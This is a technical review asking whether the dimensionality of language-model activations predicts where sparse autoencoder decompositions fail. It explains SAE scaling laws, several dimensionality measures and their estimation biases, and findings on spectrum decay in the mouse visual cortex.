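# Does the dimensionality of a language model's representations predict where sparse feature decompositions fail?

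## How sparse dictionaries work and how their failures are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, mostly apply SAEs to large language models. They hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a date, so that the few directions in use at a given moment describe what the model's internal state represents. The description is always incomplete, much more so at some layers of a model than at others.

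A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, while the larger Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Researchers often fit SAEs there because it carries whatever one layer passes on to the next.

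### Features as directions

The case for SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version in which each feature (some property of the input) has its own direction in activation space. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as the step from features to vector is linear. Early evidence came from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists later findings, including directions that track place and time and one that separates true statements from false ones.

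SAEs also assume that any one activation contains only a few of the features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, state this separately as the sparsity hypothesis. They found that activations in several small language models fitted a sparse sum much better than control data did. The linearity assumption has no single settled form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as several hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear map can read them back.

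The list of directions is long because a language model presumably has to represent more features than its space has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. A model can therefore store more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, since reading along one feature's direction also picks up a bit of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

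*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, reading along its direction gives t and reading along each of the other two gives −t/2. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero. The activation is also zero when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore works when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in toy networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four,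 and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in data, returns at most as many directions as the data has dimensions, so it cannot separate a larger number of features.

### One activation through an SAE

An SAE has three steps. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix E, which gives one score per dictionary direction. A selection step sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its direction, adds up the results and puts the offset back. With D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, and x̂ for the reconstruction:

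z = select(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

The number of directions in D is the width n, and the number of nonzero entries in z is the sparsity k, or L0. Widths range from a few thousand to tens of millions. Templeton and co-authors trained an SAE with 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

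Their selection rule, TopK, keeps the k largest scores on each token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs with a different rule, JumpReLU, which gives each direction its own learned threshold. JumpReLU leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, so the number of active directions can vary from token to token.

In a small example, a layer has three dimensions, the dictionary has five directions of length one, and the activation is x = (3.8, 3.4, 2). The offset is zero, and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x.

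| Dictionary direction | Score | TopK with k = 2 | ReLU after lowering all scores by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.84 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps the 5 and the 2, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). That misses x by (0.8, −0.6, 0). The squared length of the miss is 1 and the squared length of x is 30, so the normalised error is about 3 percent. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 would give the same result. Including the third direction would remove the error but make the description longer. A wider dictionary could also remove it with only two active directions, if it contained a direction along (3.8, 3.4, 0) and the encoder used that instead of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Extra width lowers error at fixed sparsity in roughly this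 way, by adding directions closer to the combinations that occur. The lower error does not establish whether such a direction is a feature of the model or just a convenient average.

The last column shows a fault in the older design, which used a plain ReLU. A direction often gets a small positive score even when its feature is absent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that a ReLU can remove these false positives only with a lower bias, which also shrinks the scores of features that are present. In the example, the strengths fall to 3.5 and 0.5, and the error rises from 3 to 18 percent.

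Training adjusts E, D and the offsets by gradient descent over a large sample of activations. For TopK, the loss is just the squared distance between x and x̂, since k already fixes the sparsity. The older ReLU design adds a penalty on the sum of the scores, which pushes all strengths towards zero. JumpReLU adds a penalty on the number of active directions. That number changes in whole steps, so ordinary gradients can't be used to adjust the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the average loss from scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

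### What counts as failure

"This layer is hard to decompose" can mean at least five things.

The simplest kind of failure is high reconstruction error at a given width and sparsity, but papers divide this error by different quantities. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, as in the example above. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. When all activations share a large common offset, the first method gives a much lower figure for the same dictionary.

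Widening the dictionary may also do little to reduce a layer's error. If the error is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the dictionary's width and α is the width exponent, each doubling of the width cuts the error by about 12 percent at α = 0.18 and about 3 percent at α = 0.05. A layer can have high error today and a large exponent, in which case using more computing power to train a wider dictionary would remove much of the error.

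Another measure is the error floor, the error that a fitted curve predicts would remain at a given sparsity no matter how wide the SAE is. The floor can't be observed directly, and estimating it requires SAEs of at least three widths at the same layer, which most layers of most models do not have.

Dead features are dictionary directions that never activate on a large sample of text, usually 10 million tokens. (Papers often call dictionary directions "features", which assumes they match the model's own features.) Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of a dictionary's directions were dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training the dead directions to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Dead features make a dictionary's effective width smaller than its nominal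 width, so a training problem can be mistaken for a property of the layer.

The fifth kind of failure is damage to the model's predictions. Researchers replace the true activation with the reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. How severe the damage looks depends heavily on the comparison used. Setting the activation to zero wrecks the model's predictions, and the 16-million-direction SAE on GPT-4 avoids 98.2 percent of that damage. Yet with the same SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

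Reconstruction error and damage to predictions can disagree, so the ranking of a model's layers can depend on which measure is used. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary width, at one layer and a fixed sparsity, the two measures changed together along a clean power law. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, reconstruction error grew with depth and then fell over the last two layers, but the damage to predictions was still severe there. The measures also disagree on the first token of a text. In most layers its activation is more than ten times as long as the others and very easy to reconstruct in relative terms, yet replacing it with its reconstruction hurts predictions more than doing so at other positions.

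One reason is that squared error weights a direction by its variance, and a high-variance direction may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and co-authors in which 593 of an ordinary SAE's dictionary directions clustered around a single high-variance direction. Altering that direction at any token after the first barely changed the model's output. The five measures also don't test whether the dictionary contains the right directions. The same survey describes a synthetic experiment in which Korznikov and co-authors planted 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two kinds of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the planted directions.

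### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error follows a regular curve in width and sparsity together. In the notation of Zaher and colleagues the law reads:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the reconstruction error of an SAE trained until it stops improving. The product A(k) · n^(−α(k)) is the part that width can reduce: A(k) sets its size and α(k) is the width exponent. B(k) is the floor. All three depend on how many directions may be active, and the published constants give

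A(k) = 0.61 · k^0.26, α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, B(k) = 0.27 · k^(−0.085).

The exponent rises with k, so a wider dictionary helps more when more of its directions can be active at once. The floor falls slowly with k. A(k) grows with k, even though more active directions should mean less error, but the larger exponent outweighs this growth for any dictionary wider than about 500 directions. The law holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

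At k = 50, the exponent is 0.181 and the floor is 0.19. The formula gives an error of 0.48 for a dictionary of 16,384 directions and 0.33 for one of about a million. This 64-fold increase in width removes less than a third of the error, and the floor makes up more than half of what remains. A floor can easily be mistaken for a low exponent, since a plain power law through those two points, with no floor term, would have an exponent of 0.09, half the fitted value.

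All of these constants come from one point in GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through its layers. Gao and colleagues wanted a late layer that would hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They also compared models of different sizes from the same family. At fixed k, the larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error and had worse exponents. The difficulty of reconstruction therefore depends on the activations as well as on the SAE.

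The researchers had expected no error floor, because a dictionary of unlimited width could place a direction almost exactly on every activation and reconstruct everything with k = 1. They kept the floor term, B, because the curve fitted substantially worse without it, but they do not claim to understand it fully. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that widening the dictionary reduces error much more slowly for the less structured ones. Pure noise would be the extreme case, and an SAE trained on Gaussian noise did improve very slowly with width. If they are right, B may not be a true limit, but only a part of the error that shrinks too slowly to notice over the widths tried so far. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the constant describes an extrapolated curve and that nobody has proved the error is irreducible.

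A law fitted at one layer may not hold at others. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that the activations of four BERT models, an older family of language models from Google, were sparsest in the first and last layers. Zaher and colleagues have since found that SAE error varies sharply across the layers of Gemma 2. A layer's dimensionality might predict where reconstruction error will be high. If one layer spreads its activations over many more dimensions than another, the same number of directions, k, should capture less of them.

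## Four ways to measure the dimensionality of a representation

A layer's activations over many tokens form a cloud of points, one per token. The cloud may be long in a few directions and thin in the rest, and the number of dimensions it uses then depends on how much the thin directions should count. The participation ratio, the effective rank and the spectral exponent all describe how the cloud's variance is divided among perpendicular directions. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of directions in which one can move locally without leaving the cloud.

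### The covariance matrix and its spectrum

For N activations x₁, …, x_N with mean x̄, each written as a column of d numbers, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/(N − 1)) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

The covariance matrix C has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components. The first points in the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later one points in the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component. The eigenvalues in descending order make up the variance spectrum, and they add up to the total variance.

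Some papers instead use the singular values of the matrix that has one activation per row. If the data are centred, each singular value σᵢ is proportional to the square root of λᵢ. An eigenvalue 100 times as large as another therefore corresponds to a singular value only 10 times as large, so low-variance dimensions count for more.

### Three summaries of the spectrum

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

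PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue would raise the rank of the matrix by one but barely change the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that a cloud with participation ratio D typically has 70 to 80 percent of its variance in its top D dimensions.

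The effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With D equal eigenvalues, the effective rank is also D. For any other spectrum, it is higher than the participation ratio, which squares the shares and so gives less weight to the small ones. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this inequality from the same formulas.

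A second version of the effective rank uses singular values instead of eigenvalues, so that pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ. Papers disagree about which version is the original. *OpticalRec* (2026) attributes the singular-value definition to Roy and Vetterli, while *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* attributes the eigenvalue definition to them. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both versions and calls the singular-value one RankMe, a common name for it in machine learning.

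The spectral exponent s describes the shape of the spectrum instead of counting dimensions. If λᵢ is proportional to i^(−s), a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i is a straight line with slope −s. Researchers usually estimate s by fitting a line to this plot by least squares over some range of i. When s is small, the spectrum decays slowly and much of the variance is spread across many minor dimensions.

### The same spectra under each measure

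Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its eigenvalues follow an exact power law.

| Spectral exponent s | Variance in the top 50 dimensions | Participation ratio | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 510 | 787 | 959 |
| 1 | 60% | 34 | 180 | 787 |
| 2 | 99% | 2.5 | 5.1 | 180 |

For s = 1, a layer uses 34, 180 or 787 dimensions depending on the measure, even though all three figures come from the same spectrum with no estimation error. The figures 787 and 180 each appear twice because taking square roots halves the exponent, so the singular-value version at s = 1 is the same as the eigenvalue version at s = 0.5. The rule of thumb about 70 to 80 percent of the variance also fails at s = 1, where the top 34 dimensions have only 55 percent.

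The size of the space also affects the participation ratio, but only when decay is slow. Doubling the space to 2,000 dimensions raises the ratio from 510 to 947 at s = 0.5 and from 34 to 41 at s = 1. At s = 2 the ratio stays at 2.5 however many dimensions the model has. A larger model can therefore have a higher participation ratio than a smaller one with the same exponent, because it has more minor dimensions.

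In a real model the two effective ranks can be even further apart. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured them in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024-dimensional activations. At layer 14 of 28, the effective rank was 1.06 from eigenvalues and about 120 from singular values. A single direction accounted for 99.5 percent of the variance, so the participation ratio can't exceed 1.01. This direction dominated because of the outlier activations that many language models have in their middle layers. Rescaling every token's activation to the same length before computing the covariance raised the two effective ranks to 309 and 718. At the last layer, where no single direction dominated, the rescaling made almost no difference.

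A paper that reports "the effective rank of layer 14" without these details therefore reports very little. Comparing only trends doesn't help either, because centring can change whether the measure rises or falls. The original RankMe skips centring, which makes little difference for the unmodified model (120.1 without centring, 121.2 with it). But when Wang damaged the model by training it at too high a learning rate, the uncentred value fell in all three runs, while the centred value rose in two of them.

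The participation ratio has the same ambiguity, although it affects fewer papers. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies the formula to singular values, which would give 510 instead of 34 on the s = 1 spectrum above.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

The measures so far treat the cloud as a stretched ball. Intrinsic dimension also works when the cloud is a bent sheet or a tangled thread. A sheet has intrinsic dimension 2 even when it is rolled up in a 1,000-dimensional space, because two numbers are enough to locate a point on it.

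The most widely used estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points are spread evenly, at least out to the second neighbour, over a region of dimension m. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. A ball of half that radius has a fraction (1/2)^m of the volume, so this is the chance that the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first: one half on a line, one quarter on a plane, about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. More generally, if μ = r₂/r₁ and F(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ, then

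F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−m), and so −ln(1 − F(μ)) = m · ln μ

The density of the points no longer appears in the formula. To estimate m, one computes μ for every point, sorts the N values, and sets F for the i-th smallest to i/N. One then plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of m. A quicker estimate is one divided by the average of ln μ.

Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a sheet curled up in three dimensions. For a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to avoid edge effects, they estimated 14.09. Their estimate for a 20-dimensional cloud with some extremely distant points was only 6.05, because a few huge ratios changed the slope of the fitted line. Leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of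 the method.

### Where linear and intrinsic dimension part

For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it, but a participation ratio of 2, because its variance divides equally between two perpendicular directions.

The gap between the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can be arbitrarily large. For example, as t runs from 0 to 2π, the 100 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t trace a curve. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 100, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because t alone locates every point. The two measures differ because the curve bends. Curvature estimators measure this bending directly, by how far the point cloud departs from a flat local approximation.

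Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than the participation ratio. A Gaussian cloud with the s = 2 spectrum from the table varies in all 1,000 directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 1,000 by the strict definition, but its participation ratio is 2.5. Hadfield gives a milder example of 1,000 points in a plane, where TwoNN estimated 1.94 dimensions and the participation ratio, computed from singular values, was 1.51. The participation ratio was lower because it gives less weight to the direction in which the points vary less.

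We can't tell from a layer's participation ratio whether its activations vary in many independent ways or only a few. An SAE builds its reconstruction out of straight directions, so it could need many of them to describe even a layer with low intrinsic dimension.

### Too few samples

With N activations, the centred covariance matrix has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of the layer's true dimensionality. Small samples also make the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small, which lowers the participation ratio and steepens the fitted spectrum.

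Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law for the participation ratio that one gets by putting sample values straight into the formula. In brain recordings it depends on the number of stimuli and on the number of neurons recorded. For a language model every coordinate is available, so only the number of inputs P matters:

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/PR(true)

With 100 tokens, a layer whose true value is 510 would appear to have about 84 dimensions, and one whose true value is 34 would appear to have about 25. The first layer would still rank higher, but the ratio between them would fall from 15 to about 3. With 10,000 tokens, the figures would be about 485 and 34. The law assumes centred data, activations of roughly equal length and large values of P and PR, so outlier tokens could make it inaccurate.

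The bias arises because the denominator of the participation ratio can be written as an average of squared dot products over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. These self-pairs give large products regardless of the dimensionality, and in a small sample they make up a noticeable share of the total. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves out every term in which a sample or a neuron appears twice. It recovered the true value on synthetic data with 50 dimensions.

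They also tried it on Llama 3, an open language model from Meta with 4,096-dimensional activations, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer but still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The correction revealed finer differences between layers. A small sample can therefore be more reliable for ranking layers by dimensionality than for estimating how many dimensions each layer has.

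### Noise and the fitting range

Brain recordings vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, and this extra variance looks like extra dimensions. Chun and colleagues remove it by combining two recordings of the same stimuli, an idea related to the cross-validated spectra that neuroscientists use. A language model's activations have no such noise apart from rounding, since the same text gives the same vectors each time. They can still contain small, unstructured variation, which affects an estimator in much the same way. If this variation is equal in every direction, it adds the same amount to each eigenvalue, which flattens the end of the spectrum and makes the estimate of s too small.

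The spectral exponent also depends on which dimensions are fitted. If λᵢ is proportional to 1/(i + 50), the spectrum is nearly flat at first and then bends down, so the fitted exponent is about 0.07 over the first ten dimensions and about 0.85 between the 200th and the 400th. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fits dimensions 100 to 200 in 12-layer language models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. The window moves because larger models learn more distinct directions, which pushes the tail of the spectrum further out. This is sensible, but it means the paper's exponents can't be compared with those from papers that fit the whole spectrum.

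Some spectra don't follow a power law. *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) judged each fit by the r² of the line, the share of variation it accounts for, and counted a fit as good only above 0.6. Several higher visual areas of the human brain fell short of this, although effective rank tended to be higher in such areas. An exponent would mean little for those areas, but a count of dimensions is still meaningful.

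### Why estimates of intrinsic dimension go wrong

TwoNN depends on small differences in distance. The average of ln μ is 1/m, so in a 100-dimensional cloud the second neighbour is typically about 1 percent further away than the first. Anything that changes distances by a similar amount therefore affects the estimate.

Noise spreads points in every direction at short distances, which can inflate TwoNN's estimate. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), TwoNN overestimated the dimension of slightly noisy spheres by factors of roughly 2 to 18, with 500 points in a 32-dimensional space. Its estimate for a one-dimensional shape was 18.7. Facco and colleagues had earlier shown that the estimate depends on the distance between neighbours. They took points on a plane and added very small noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points, the neighbours were far enough apart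 for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. Adding more points brought the neighbours closer together and raised the estimate. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range over which the estimate stays constant.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative called Gride, which compares more distant neighbours to vary the scale without discarding data. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) applied Gride to Qwen3-8B and found that the result can depend on the scale. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. When the two classes were matched at 25 different words with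 400 examples each, prepositions came out higher.

Osman and colleagues attribute the reversal to the clustering of activations for the same word. With 10,000 samples and 100 different nouns, each noun has 100 samples. An estimate that uses no neighbour beyond the 99th mostly measures how one noun varies with its context, while one that compares the 200th neighbour with the 400th measures how nouns differ from each other. The change begins when the neighbourhood size equals the number of samples per word, which they confirmed at six scales without fitting any parameters. The choice of text can therefore raise or lower a layer's estimate for the same model.

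Estimates are usually too low when the true dimension is high. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. TwoNN and a related estimator that uses more neighbours both fell further short as the true dimension grew. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes this to the number of samples required, which grows exponentially with the dimension, so high estimates are best read as lower bounds. Estimates can also be too high. Facco and colleagues reported that TwoNN overestimates on cubes and Gaussian clouds in their own tests, which went up to dimension 20, although *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) reports substantial underestimates on such data. Curvature also pushes estimates up, according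 to *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020).

*Less is More* (2025) found that TwoNN estimates for language-model tokens stabilised as the sample grew. This is only partly reassuring, because an estimate can stabilise well below the true value if the sample needed is exponentially large. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a newer estimator converges to the true value whatever distribution the data come from, but this guarantee applies only to unlimited data. Methods that fit a flat patch to each neighbourhood have the same problem, and *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) advises against them for very high-dimensional data.

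Estimates of intrinsic dimension may be wrong even about whether it rises or falls between layers. Schulte and Rügamer proved that intrinsic dimension can't increase under a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as the layers of most networks do. Yet the estimates rise over the early layers of the open language model families Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia. The theorem doesn't quite settle the matter for a single token's activation, which can gain dimensions when attention brings in information from other tokens.

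They also argue that the strict intrinsic dimension of a model's activations is zero, because text consists of discrete tokens and the possible activations can be listed one by one. Any positive estimate therefore describes how the points are spaced at some chosen scale. In their experiments, the estimates rose and fell across layers together with the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. If that holds generally, an intrinsic-dimension estimate partly repeats what the variance spectrum already shows, so it adds less to a comparison of layers than its definition suggests.

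### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Some authors call an activation spectrum heavy-tailed when it decays slowly, so that many minor dimensions together have a lot of variance. Slow decay corresponds to a small s in the notation used here.

Others use "heavy-tailed" for activations with a few extreme values, such as when some tokens have vectors many times longer than the rest. These tend to have the opposite effect on the spectrum, because they concentrate variance in one or two directions. The leading eigenvalue is then much larger than the others and the participation ratio drops towards 1, as it must at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B. Someone who read that "heavy-tailed layers are hard to decompose" would need to know which sense the writer meant before deciding which layers to look at.

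The word also has a long history in research on weight matrices, the learned numbers by which a network multiplies its activations. Hadfield summarises work by Martin, Mahoney and Hinrichs, who multiplied each weight matrix by its own transpose and computed the eigenvalues. They found that in well-trained networks the number of eigenvalues of a given size λ falls off as λ^(−a). They associate the best training with values of a near 2, and overfitting with values below 2. When ranked from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues follow a power law with s = 1/(a − 1), so a = 3 corresponds to s = 0.5, a = 2 to s = 1, and a = 1.5 to s = 2. In this literature, a heavier tail means a smaller a and therefore a larger s, so the ranked eigenvalues decay faster.

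Weights and activations are also different objects, and *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) measured them separately during the training of a small language model. A theorem by Hadfield relates the two for large random matrices with power-law spectra whose main directions are unrelated. It uses the singular-value participation ratio as a fraction of the available dimensions. When a weight matrix multiplies a set of activations, the fraction for the output is at most the smaller of the two original fractions and at least their product. If the fractions are 0.6 for the activations and 0.5 for the weights, the output's is between 0.3 and 0.5. The weights alone set an upper limit on the output's dimensionality, but one has to measure the activations to know how far below that limit it could fall.

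## What recordings from the visual cortex show about spectrum decay

The best-known measurement of a spectral exponent comes from mice. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) reports simultaneous recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mice were awake and saw 2,800 photographs twice each. The variance of the i-th principal component fell roughly as 1/i, so s was close to 1. Neuroscientists have since argued over whether that exponent is right and how much the minor dimensions matter.

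Stringer and colleagues used a cross-validated form of principal component analysis (PCA) so that noise between the two showings would not look like extra dimensions. They found the principal components from the responses to one showing, then measured how the responses along each component varied together across the two showings. Suppose an image's true response along some component is a, and noise adds e₁ the first time and e₂ the second. Across images, the product (a + e₁)(a + e₂) averages to the mean of a², because the noise in one showing is unrelated to the signal and to the noise in the other. For a component that contains only noise, the product averages to zero. A minor dimension therefore counts only if the same images change the neurons' responses along it in the same way both times.

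The power law in the neurons persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the correlations between pixels. This suggests that the, neurons' power law doesn't simply reflect the power-law spectrum of photographs. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque monkeys too, though from only 166 neurons.

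The measured dimensionality still depends on the images. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyzes the mouse data and reports a linear dimensionality of about 1,000 for responses to the 2,800 photographs and about 30 for responses to a set of 32.

### Why a smooth code needs fast decay

Stringer and colleagues explain the exponent as a compromise. A population of neurons can represent the most when its variance spreads over many uncorrelated dimensions, so a flat spectrum is efficient. But a slight change to an image should change the response only slightly. They proved that if the images vary in d dimensions, a code that is smooth in this sense (differentiable, in mathematical terms) needs

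s > 1 + 2/d

The reason is easiest to see for d = 1, for example a striped pattern that can only rotate through an angle θ. If the code treats all angles alike, its principal components are sine and cosine waves in θ, one pair at each frequency k. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k and its variance by k², so the squared rate at which the response changes is a sum of terms k²λ. These terms scale as i^(2−s), and their sum is finite only if s exceeds 3. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies up to k grows as k^d, so the i-th component has a frequency of about i^(1/d). The terms then scale as i^(2/d − s), and their sum is finite only if s exceeds 1 + 2/d.

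The curve from the previous section with 100 equally strong coordinates, from cos t to sin 50t, has a flat spectrum. As t increases, a point on the curve moves about 29 times as fast as a point on a circle of the same radius. Adding higher frequencies would raise the speed without limit.

Photographs differ in many ways, so d is large and the bound is barely above 1. An exponent near 1 would make the mouse's code about as high-dimensional as a smooth code can be. The bound predicts faster decay for simpler images. Stringer and colleagues tested this by showing mice images that varied in only a few dimensions.

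| Images | Dimensions d | Lower bound on s | Measured s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified photographs | 8 | 1.25 | about 1.5 |
| Simplified photographs | 4 | 1.5 | about 1.7 |
| Striped gratings at different angles | 1 | 3 | about 3.5 |

All three exponents are above the bound, and they rise as d falls. The exponent for gratings is estimated from few dimensions, since 32 gratings can give at most 31 nonzero eigenvalues.

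The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many neurons, as Nassar and colleagues (2020) note in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. With 10,000 neurons the sum is always finite, so a spectrum that decayed too slowly would mean that the code is very sensitive to small changes in the image, not that it is non-differentiable.

It is less clear that 1 is the best exponent. Nassar and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with a penalty that pushed their spectra towards 1/i. These networks withstood adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors) better than networks trained without the penalty. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tried a range of exponents and found that densely connected networks did better still with exponents of 2 to 3. For convolutional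 networks, the best exponent depended on the task and on whether the goal was accuracy or robustness. Networks that learn a task well might end up with an exponent near 1 without it causing their success.

### The reanalysis of the mouse recordings

Cross-validated PCA takes its components from a single showing, so they are the main directions of signal and noise combined. If the noise is strong and varies along different directions from the signal, the method measures the signal along the wrong axes. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, simulated recordings with a known power law and noise modelled on the mouse data, and found that the method underestimated s. This bias can make a code that obeys the smoothness bound appear to break it, but not the reverse.

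Their alternative estimates the means of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on, without estimating directions, and then looks for a spectrum with the same means. Each estimate uses products of responses to different images and different showings, so neither noise nor a shortage of images biases it. Chun and colleagues' correction to the participation ratio uses a similar method.

In all seven of the original recordings, a broken power law fitted better than a single one. The exponent was about 0.5 over the first ten dimensions and about 1.2 after that, so the spectrum decays more slowly than 1/i at first and faster later.

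Compared with an exact 1/i law over 10,000 dimensions, Pospisil and Pillow's fit moves only about 9 percent of the total variance into the top 357 dimensions from those further down. The first ten dimensions have about 30 percent of the variance in both cases, so the difference is in the next few hundred. The fit needs 357 dimensions on average to reach 75 percent of the variance. The 1/i law would put 66 percent in the top 357 and needs 902 dimensions to reach 75 percent.

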